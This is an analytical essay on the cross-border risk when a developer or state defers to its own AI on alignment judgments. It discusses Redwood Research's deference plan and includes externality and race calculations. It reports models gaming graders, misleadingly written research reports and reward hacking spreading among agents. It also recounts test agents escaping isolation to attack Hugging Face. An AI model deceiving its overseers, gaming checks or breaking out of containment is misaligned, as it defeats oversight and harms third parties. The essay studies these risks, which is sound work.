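# The risk to other countries when one developer or state lets its own AI judge alignment

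## What it means to let an AI judge alignment, and why other countries object

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend and does not seek power against them. Engineers cannot simply look inside a system to see whether it is aligned, because they do not write its aims directly. They train it by having a computer adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and the system acquires aims of some kind along with its skills. Somebody therefore has to make an alignment judgment, which is a decision about whether the system is aligned well enough for its developer to train it further, give it more freedom or release it. So far people have made this judgment, using tests, monitoring and a good deal of argument.

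People may not go on judging for themselves whether AI systems are aligned. AI systems now do much of the research that goes into the next AI systems, and some safety researchers expect a point at which people can no longer check an AI's verdict on its successor and must either rely on it or stop development. Relying on it is deference. A developer or state, the deferring actor, would make that choice, but a bad choice could harm anyone. A powerful AI system that turned against its makers would endanger people in every country. Most of those people are outsiders, meaning that their governments host no leading developer and need not have been consulted.

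### From helper to judge

Developers want AI systems to do alignment research because they expect to need a lot of it quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company uses its own AI, expresses the hope that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. It also acknowledges that OpenAI does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without people, and that the company cannot assume alignment work will keep pace with the systems' growing abilities. If AI speeds up the research that makes systems more capable, people working on alignment at human speed will fall behind unless AI speeds up their work too.

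There is some evidence that it can. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published an experiment in which it gave an open alignment problem to a group of Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long pieces of work by themselves). The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it, the task was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

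People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, though. Anyone at the company could see how well the agents had done, and that the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. There is no such rubric for whether a new model, more capable than any before it, would turn on its makers if it got a good opportunity. An AI could study the new model for the equivalent of several human years and deliver a long, technical and possibly correct report, and a person could read the conclusion without being able to reproduce it. The AI would then be acting as a judge, because people would be trusting its conclusion without being able to check its work.

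### How much of the research AI systems do in late 2026

By their own measurements, the leading developers have come a long way towards this point but have not reached it. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August; before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. People still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

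Anthropic uses a different measure, a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while humans only supervise. A Chinese news item on the same figures, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that Claude did the rating. It also reports that the share Claude led had been under 1% in February, that Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and that it ran none of the measured work with full autonomy.

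It is harder to say how much this speeds up progress. METR, an outside evaluation group, spent eleven weeks on the question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR tentatively attributes some 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A foreign ministry will therefore have less evidence to go on than the evaluators Anthropic let in.

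AI models are still weak at inventing methods from scratch. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two frontier models 3,000 hours of processor time each to devise a new training method. The better of the two achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human-designed method, and both wrote up their results so misleadingly that the researchers had to check everything.

That checking is scarce. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated Claude reviewer already examines proposed changes to the company's code. According to IT之家, the company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to a human. None of this hands the alignment judgment to an AI, but much of the evidence behind that judgment now reaches people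 only after an automated system has sorted it. Deference to AI is therefore a matter of degree.

### What deference requires

Redwood Research, a group that works on keeping control of AI systems that may be misaligned, describes the last step in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. Deferring there means having AI systems do virtually all of the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, managing risks from outside the project and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, humans use and trust the AI for everything, and they no longer have control, in that they would be in trouble if the AI were trying to gain power for its own ends.

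Both marks come in degrees, so a developer can defer partially. It might keep safeguards that would catch some of the milder kinds of misalignment. It might trust the AI's technical work but leave strategy to people until a later model is good enough at strategy too. Or it might defer task by task, which Redwood Research expects to matter well before anyone defers fully.

The alignment judgment is the part of this that concerns other countries most. For them, a developer defers when it relies on an AI's judgment of alignment without being able to check it independently. The deference is full if it covers everything and partial if humans keep some of the judgment. A company can move from one to the other without telling anybody, and may have reason to hide it. Redwood Research points out that deferring to an AI sounds more frightening than training a stronger one, so companies may want to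 deny that they are deferring, even while they do it wherever it is profitable and so take on most of the risk.

For deference to go well, the AI must not be scheming. A scheming AI has aims its developers did not intend, hides them, and behaves well when observed so that it can act on them later. Ordinary testing is a poor defence because a schemer does as well on the tests as an honest system, or better. Commercial pressure does not help either, because customers cannot tell the two apart. Redwood Research mostly sets scheming aside to discuss other problems, but it guesses that if a developer takes reasonable care and has months to spare, most of the remaining danger would come from schemers.

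Besides being honest, the AI must be competent and diligent on work that is hard to check, meaning open-ended, conceptually confusing questions with little or no real-world feedback. Training works best when someone can score the answers, so a system might become excellent at scorable tasks but remain careless or overconfident on a question such as whether a new kind of model is safe. The proposed remedy is to rule out whatever would make behavioural tests misleading, then build those tests and use them to improve the system without merely teaching it to pass. At least some of the tests must show that good conduct on checkable work carries over to work nobody can check. Redwood Research suggests aiming for the judgment of top human experts in safety research, but admits that nobody really knows what level would suffice.

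The first AI does not have to be perfect, and much of the optimism about deference depends on this. If it is aligned, wise and competent enough, it will try to make its successor more so, and that successor will do the same for the next. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this happens the "Basin of Good Deference". Redwood is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how hard it is to get into. Given a good start, it puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks successfully at perhaps over 90%, with only a month or so of lead over outside dangers. But the developer cannot verify that the start is good. A first judge with a subtle flaw could presumably build that flaw into its successor and then find nothing wrong with the successor.

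A leading project might defer to its AIs before it is sure it can trust them, mainly because the alternatives could be worse. Redwood Research thinks that when a project is in a great hurry and less careful rivals are close behind, full deference to AIs only slightly above the necessary level of ability is probably the best strategy available. It also thinks that doing so poses "huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better. With little enough time left, it could make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming. These arguments are all made from the perspective of a leading project.

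Under the plan, the trusted AIs would also remain under the authority of some group of humans, such as a component of the United States government. Their duties include handling threats from abroad, and they might buy time by "coordinating with or sabotaging foreign adversaries". So even if deference works as intended, most of the world's population would be outside the group the AI answers to.

### State A, State B and the smoke

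Suppose that State A hosts one of the leading developers, whose current model does most of its alignment research. From next year, the company plans to have the model examine each successor and decide whether it is safe to train further and to release. Staff will read the model's verdict but will not be able to check it, because the analysis is too long for them to work through and rests on ideas they only partly understand. The company will therefore defer fully to the model on alignment. State A's government knows of the plan and allows it.

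State B has no such developer. Its people and companies use models built in State A, its regulators have no authority over the firm that builds them, and its officials learn of the plan from the news. These officials object that other people are risking their citizens' lives, and they can object without claiming to know that the model is misaligned.

Economists would recognise the complaint as one about an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision and that the decider has no reason to count. Someone who heats a house with a wood stove weighs the price of logs against the warmth. The owner may be a decent person, but ignores the smoke that drifts into the neighbour's bedroom because nobody charges for it.

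Unlike the stove owner, the developer in State A has reason to count some of the harm from a catastrophe, because its own staff would be among the victims. It has less reason to count the harm to everyone else. Other countries could also benefit from its work. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper for people worldwide, and State B would share in that without having paid for the research. But the benefits and dangers may weigh differently at home and abroad. Redwood Research imagines company leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. A schoolteacher in State B would bear the same 30% risk but gain little or nothing from those leaders being the ones who build it.

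State B's case can now go into numbered steps.

1. Deference carries some chance of catastrophe. (Empirical.)
2. The harm would not stop at State A's borders. (Empirical.)
3. Outsiders have not agreed to bear this risk. (Empirical, with a moral question inside it.)
4. Nobody compensates them for bearing it. (Empirical, and partly legal.)
5. Whoever exposes others to a grave risk, without their agreement and without compensation, owes them a say in the decision. (Moral.)
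6. International law requires a state to give such a say to other states that a dangerous activity on its territory may harm. (Legal.)
7. Therefore State A and its developer owe outsiders a say.

The argument needs only one of premises 5 and 6. State B can use the moral principle alone to argue that State A is treating it unfairly. If the legal principle holds, State B can claim a right, and State A might then have to respond in court or at least justify itself in terms of its obligations. Without either principle, the first four premises describe an undesirable situation but don't establish what anyone owes.

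Few people who have thought about deference would deny that it carries some chance of catastrophe. But declining to defer also carries some chance of catastrophe, so this premise is too weak to support State B's objection on its own. State B needs to show that the danger is greater if the developer defers than if it does not. There is evidence that an AI's judgment can fail, but a failure does not add to the danger if human judgment would have failed in the same place.

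Whether the harm crosses borders depends on the kind of catastrophe. A model that seizes power, or helps its successor do so, endangers every country, while one that wrecks its developer's own computers is a problem only for State A.

Whether outsiders have agreed to the risk is partly a moral question. The developer did not ask State B, but State A could reply that State B's people buy the models and welcome the benefits, and people may disagree about whether that amounts to agreement. Whether State B would be compensated is also unclear. No payment is planned, but the law might let its citizens sue afterward, though a right to sue may or may not be worth anything after a disaster of this size.

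The argument depends mostly on the moral principle in premise 5, which is less obvious than it looks. People routinely impose risks on strangers without asking them. Drivers do, and so do airlines that fly over towns, yet nobody thinks each person under the flight path is owed a say in each flight. The principle covers only grave risks, so a defender has to explain how grave a risk must be, whether a tiny chance of an enormous harm qualifies, and how deference differs from ordinary risks such as driving. The legal premise also needs further argument, because states made the relevant rules with smoke, rivers and radioactive fallout in mind, and a defender has to show that they extend to a company's decision to trust its software.

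The conclusion also leaves open what having a say means. It could mean a right to be informed of the decision, to be consulted before it, to take part in it jointly, or to veto it. A veto for every government would come close to a ban, while a right only to be informed would let State A's developer accept all seven steps, notify State B and go ahead on the planned date.

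## Does the decision add to the risk that people abroad already face?

State A's developer will build powerful AI systems whether or not it lets one of them judge the others' alignment, and people in State B already face the risk that such a system is misaligned. State B's objection to letting an AI make that judgment depends on how much doing so adds to the risk.

### From a wrong verdict to harm abroad

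Suppose the company's current model examines a successor and reports that it is safe, when in fact it has aims that nobody intended. No one in State B is worse off yet. The company then acts on the report and gives the successor more training, computers and freedom. The staff can't follow the analysis behind the report, so they don't catch the mistake. By the time the successor's behaviour reveals it, they may no longer be able to shut the successor down.

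The successor could affect State B in several ways. If it can break into computers, it can do so across borders. Banks, hospitals and power companies in State B might buy it as a product and connect it to everything they run, with only the developer's assurance that it is safe. State A's armed forces might put it in charge of weapons, or it might help someone build new ones.

Most of this chain exists without deference. Training produces the misaligned aims, and a system that human judges had approved could reach State B by the same routes. Deference removes a check in the middle of the chain, where people might have disagreed with the AI. It adds to State B's risk when the AI approves a dangerous successor that people would have stopped, and reduces that risk when the AI stops one that people would have approved. Deference may also leave less time to find out what is wrong with each system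 before the next is built, since a company that doesn't wait for human review can build successors faster.

Nobody has fully deferred to an AI on alignment and measured the results, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from research and coding tasks that people could still check.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores what the model does and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn from this to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which the model has learned by watching its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell. They trained two copies of the same model, each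 on a different set of made-up documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that favoured finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that favoured honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 evaluations of trivial coding style choices, later versions also leaned further towards whatever style the grader supposedly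 favoured.

These versions had no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Still, ordinary alignment tests are a poor way to rule the problem out, because a model that aims to please graders will try to please the graders of those tests too. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised that a conflict between grader and user was a test, and sided with the user.

Human judges would have the same trouble with a successor like this, so the result does not by itself count against deference. But the AI judge has been through the same kind of training as the model it judges. If asked whether a successor is safe, it might write whatever report is most likely to please its readers. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect worse if nobody can grade the report: a model that tracks a grader's approval has nothing to keep it acting as its developers intended once the grader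 is gone. Applying evidence about broken promises in coding tasks to reports on alignment is a large extrapolation.

Research reports written by AI models support this inference a little more directly. When Owen and Bye asked two frontier models to invent a training method, both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning shows that both recognised this would inflate the result. Hardly anything in their write-ups was strictly untrue, but Fable 5's mentioned the reruns only in passing and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods.

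Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The difference hardly matters for State B, because a safety report with the same faults would mislead its readers either way. Readers in this case avoided being misled because they could go back to the experiments, but under deference the company's staff would have only the report.

### Agents that copy one another

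A developer that doesn't trust one AI could ask many to check the same work, which Redwood Research mentions as an expensive way to make up for unreliable judges. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would.

In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems that included a faulty test no correct program could pass. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that fooled the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of each member's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

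Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. In one experiment a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Cheating also did not always carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over from written notes, and in the large networks nobody cheated on the second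 problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Nobody knows how often a team of agents doing alignment research would start cheating on its own.

Agents can also share a mistake without copying it from one another. Researchers cannot directly measure whether a superintelligent system would be aligned, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty on a set of questions, and judge how much the result shows about alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) argues that AI agents will make related errors in that judgment because they share weights, training and data. Together they could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong case that a system is safe, even if none of them was scheming. The paper concedes that human researchers share biases too, but expects people to have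 more trouble finding the errors in automated research. It supports this view with argument rather than measurement. If it is right, agreement among a thousand agents may provide little more assurance than the verdict of one.

### Where AI has done alignment work well

State A's company could answer with a good deal of evidence of its own. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) probably contains the best result of that year. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find ways to train known failures out of a model, one at a time. These failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's rules. For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

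The agents' best methods beat the humans' ideas. The comparison slightly favored the agents, because they could keep experimenting while the humans had one attempt each. But starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results, so they may not have needed the guidance. The best method against deception also worked on a model four and a half times larger and in a separate audit that tested the model over several turns of conversation. If AI systems can do this, a developer that refuses to use them will probably release worse models, and refusing would not make State B any safer.

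Some of Vaid's results are also encouraging for State A. The reviewer that passed one cheat in 172 was an AI, and few human reviewers would do better at that volume. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid mentions other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. But some AI judges are clearly better than others, and a company could choose a good one.

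In each of these successes, people had decided beforehand what would count as success. The August study used fixed benchmarks to judge whether a fix worked. The Claude agents that worked on weak supervisors also had a score to improve, and Anthropic found that they gamed it in ways it had not anticipated. Anthropic now sees designing the evaluations as the main bottleneck, because agents can already propose and carry out the ideas.

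AI systems have done less well on tasks that have no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They then asked the papers' authors to grade the output. The agents did all the engineering unaided but made no substantial progress on the questions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal to research on new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas, and that current research agents could not locate cheating well enough.

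Judging alignment involves both engineering and open-ended questions. Running a thousand tests on a successor is engineering, and AI systems may already do it better than people. Whether those tests would reveal a model that was hiding something is an open-ended question, and a company that defers fully to its AI lets the AI decide that too. The evidence from 2026 supports handing over much of the testing, but it gives State A little reason to hand over the decision about what the tests prove.

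### A break-in that began as an internal test

There is now a real example of the last link in the chain, from a developer's computers to somebody else's. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests, with reduced safeguards, of how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The model responsible for most of what followed was one OpenAI did not intend to release. The company had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

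About 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring. They had misunderstood the scoring, however. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that it did not include the check they were trying to get round, and that the attack gained them nothing.

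Hugging Face had nothing to do with the test. The agents reached some of its internal datasets and credentials, though it found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials, hiring outside specialists and reporting the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI identified them as its own on 20 July and announced this the next day. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

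The break-in is evidence that a model can harm a third party before its developer releases it, or even intends to. If State B's regulators plan to examine each new model when it comes on the market, they could be too late. The harm in this case was limited and repairable, and it came from agents trying to cheat on a test, but a misaligned system with larger aims might do far more. The break-in is not evidence that deferring to an AI on alignment is dangerous, because OpenAI had not done that.

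In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he argues this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law, and that he wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A court may find that defence fair, but it would be rather alarming to an official in State B, because it means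 that the next such incident could come from any of those labs.

The details also support State A's case, because people were in charge of oversight and missed the warning signs. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and other agents getting onto the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion with the help of AI.

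### What would have happened otherwise

State A can accept nearly everything so far and still deny that deferring to its AI makes State B worse off, because State B has been comparing deference with careful human judgment, which may not be available.

METR's investigators ran into this problem. They had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts of the agents' work, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If this continues, human approval of a new model could become a formality, in which a manager signs off on an analysis that nobody at the company has understood. An AI judge that the company had tested rigorously might then protect State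 B better than the manager would.

This is a good objection to comparing AI judges with unaided people, but State A's company has other choices. Its staff can use AI reviewers for most of the work and still check samples, repeat experiments and refuse to go ahead when the results are inconsistent. METR's investigators relied on AI agents they did not fully trust and still worked out what had happened. Owen and Bye had to check every result, and they were able to. In late 2026, human checking is slow and patchy but still catches problems, so a developer that gave it up now would remove some of State B's protection. That may not be true in a few years. State A's company plans to defer next year, and how much this adds to State B's risk depends largely on whether the company's staff can't check the model's verdict or whether checking would just take longer than the company wants to wait.

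If nobody can judge the successor, the company could decline to build on it. State B would presumably like that best. State A will reply that it has a rival. Suppose a developer in State C is a few months behind and would defer to its own AI after much less testing. If State A's company waits, the developer in State C takes the lead, and people in State B are exposed to the decisions of a less tested AI than the one they objected to. Compared with that outcome, deference in State A lowers their risk.

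This is the kind of rush in which Redwood Research would defer to AIs, and parts of its plan should appeal to outsiders. It would choose AIs only slightly more capable than necessary, which are less likely to scheme than stronger ones and would find it harder to take over if they did. Those AIs could develop better alignment methods and publish them, which would make rival projects safer too. Redwood Research even thinks the danger from others might sometimes justify pushing a system's abilities past the point where anyone can be confident of its alignment, for example so that the project could slow its rivals down.

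In the post, though, Redwood Research doesn't argue that deferring is the best choice in a rush, and it would much rather have more time. A bad first handover could lead straight to catastrophe. So the case depends on the assumptions that the rush is real and that the company can't get out of it.

State B has reason to question both. The company is in a hurry partly because it has chosen to be. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs, and it now says it will pace the growth of its models' abilities when safety requires it. In the same statement, it warns that many other developers' models will soon be about as capable. A leading developer with competitors close behind was therefore able to slow down, at least for a while, when it saw a good enough reason, though this does not show that it could have stopped for a year.

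The company also decides for itself whether the emergency exists. It estimates how far behind the rival is and how careless the rival would be, largely from information that outsiders can't see, and it stands to gain from concluding that it must go ahead. The developer in State C can make the same estimate about State A. Each could then defer to its own AI because it expects the other to do so, and each could be right that the other would and that stopping alone would not help. State B would then face two developers deferring in a hurry, when it would have been safer if neither had.

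None of this makes it safe for State A to stop alone. If State C would go ahead and be more careless, an official in State B might think State A had behaved badly in joining the race and still prefer that it defer to its AI now. Whether the decision adds to the risk depends partly on the date from which the risk is measured. On the day of the decision, with a reckless rival a month behind, it may add nothing. A year earlier, State A's company could still have worked slowly enough for its staff to check the work. If State C's company would have slowed down too, State A's hurry and the deference that resulted both added to the danger. If State C's company would have raced ahead regardless, State B's complaint against State A is much weaker, and State B should be talking to State C.

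## Calculating how far the actor's interest departs from the world's

Suppose that State C is not about to overtake State A, and that staff at State A's company could still check the successor if the company waited. Letting the AI judge the successor's alignment instead then increases the danger to people in State B. It might still be a good decision, because waiting has drawbacks and people everywhere could gain from having better AI sooner. State B can complain of an externality only if State A would take a risk that looks too high when everyone's gains and losses are counted equally.

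### Two conditions for going ahead

Let B be what the whole world gains if deference succeeds, L what it loses if deference fails, and p the chance of failure. (Strictly, p is only the chance of failure that deferring adds to the danger people would have faced anyway.) For the world, going ahead is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

(1 − p) × B > p × L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by L gives

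p/(1 − p) < B/L

The left side is the odds of failure. A probability of 1%, for example, means odds of 1 to 99, so for small risks the odds and the probability are almost equal. The highest p that meets the condition is the world's threshold probability, or the world's limit for short.

State A receives only part of the gain and suffers only part of the loss. Let b be its share of the gain and h its share of the loss. A government that cares only about its own residents goes ahead when (1 − p) × bB > p × hL, which rearranges to

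p/(1 − p) < (b/h) × (B/L)

The two conditions differ only by a factor of b/h. If b/h is 10, State A accepts odds of disaster ten times as high as the world should accept.

A selfish State A ignores other countries' deaths, which makes it tolerate more risk, but it also ignores their gains, which makes it more cautious. If it has 4% of the world's people and expects 4% of the gain and 4% of the deaths, the two omissions cancel out, and a completely selfish government makes the same choice as one that cares about everybody equally. The externality comes from an unequal split of gains and losses, so it disappears when b equals h. The comparison with a smoky stove leaves out the ignored gains, so it would suggest that State A, by ignoring 96% of the deaths, tolerates odds 25 times too high.

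### A worked example

These values are illustrative. State A has 4% of the world's 8 billion people, about the same share as the United States, and failure kills everyone, so h is 4%. The world's limit is 0.1%, so B is about a thousandth of L, and success is worth as much as saving 8 million lives. State A expects 40% of the gain.

State A's ratio of b to h is then 10, and its limit is about 1%. If p is 0.5%, State A goes ahead, although the risk is five times the world's limit. The expected number of deaths is 40 million, which is an average over a 1 in 200 chance that everybody dies and a 199 in 200 chance that nobody does. State A's expected loss is 1.6 million lives and its expected gain is worth 3.2 million, so the decision is good by its own reckoning. People in other countries face an expected loss of about 38 million lives for a gain worth less than 5 million.

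| State A's share of the gain (b) | State A's share of the loss (h) | State A's limit | Everyone else's limit | The world's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 1% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.025% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If State A's share of the gain falls to 4%, it would not go ahead at a risk of 0.5%, because it would be giving up 1.6 million expected lives for a gain worth about 320,000. If its share falls to 1%, perhaps because its researchers publish everything they find, State A becomes too cautious and would refuse a risk of 0.05%, even though going ahead would leave the world better off by the equivalent of 4 million lives. In that case, State B's officials should urge State A to go ahead and perhaps offer to pay for some of the work.

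In the top row of the table, outsiders get 60% of the gain and 96% of the deaths, so their own limit is 0.06%, below the world's. At a risk of 0.08%, deference is good for the world as a whole but bad for people outside State A. A State B official who wants State A to act in everyone's interest would have to accept that risk or admit to bargaining for State B instead.

h has to match State A's share of the world's population only if the catastrophe is extinction. In a smaller catastrophe, those who made the decision may suffer less than others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of 24 risks. They rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable. These ratings are weak evidence about h because they cover groups of people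 rather than countries, but they suggest that h could be below State A's population share. If h were 2%, State A's limit would rise to about 2%.

A company's ratio can be far higher than its country's. For example, if 8,000 owners and employees, a millionth of the world's people, expect one ten-thousandth of the gain, their ratio is 100 and their limit is about 9%. They all care about surviving, but they value success enough to take a 9% chance of death for it. The other 8 billion people would have to take the same chance for much less. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept more. It adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger, presumably because such actors would use the extra safety to go faster.

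### When a rival would go ahead anyway

State A's fear for its own people keeps its limit as low as 1%, but a race can remove that restraint. Suppose State A expects that if it waits, State C's developer will defer to its own AI with the same chance of failure. State A's people then face the same risk of death whatever State A does. The decision changes only State A's share of the gain, which is larger if it goes first, so it will go ahead even if p is 50%.

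Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this result from a model of two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. Each player loses D if either system fails, so D cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Players deploy too early even when they fully count their own loss, because each counts only D and the total loss is 2D. In the terms used above, the winner gets the whole gain and bears half the loss, a ratio of 2.

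Sharing the prize would close the region, because coming second would no longer be so bad. It would also bring b closer to h, and outsiders might regard their share as a form of compensation.

Tan's result depends on the strong assumptions that the loser of the race gets almost nothing and that waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. If State C's developer is more careful, or would slow down if State A did, then waiting makes State A's own people safer and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because they leave the prize intact. OpenAI's decision to delay its most advanced training runs after the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against this, though one company's delay doesn't end the race.

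*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful model, in which two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful mental work. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which can be worse than losing the race. If the catastrophe is bad enough, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. If it is somewhat less bad, both would like to pause, but each has to trust the other to do the same. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because more people now take the danger seriously. The model is compatible with Tan's, because Tan's players are already racing and each assumes the other will deploy, while the states in this model can still decide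 whether to race.

In the simple model, a state without a rival should refuse a 15% risk if its own loss would be more than about 5.7 times its own gain. Most people would probably say that the loss from extinction is much more than 5.7 times the gain from success, but the ratio depends on what success would bring.

### What waiting costs, and who pays for it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the benefits of superintelligence against the risk of extinction, considering only the interests of people now alive. The average person has perhaps 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never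 launching it when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

With Bostrom's figures, B in the simple model is 34 times L, compared with a thousandth of L in the worked example. State A's tenfold ratio then makes little difference. It raises the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 99.7%, so both State A and the rest of the world would go ahead at almost any risk.

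State A's company could still have its staff check the successor and reach superintelligence later, so deferring to its AI mostly saves time. The gain of 8 million lives in the worked example is about the number of people who die worldwide in 47 days. A limit of 0.1% would therefore be right if deferring made an AI that ended death altogether arrive seven weeks sooner. If the AI arrived a whole year sooner, the gain would be 62 million lives and the limit almost 0.8%. Both calculations overstate the gain from deferring, because no medicine would reach everyone on the first day.

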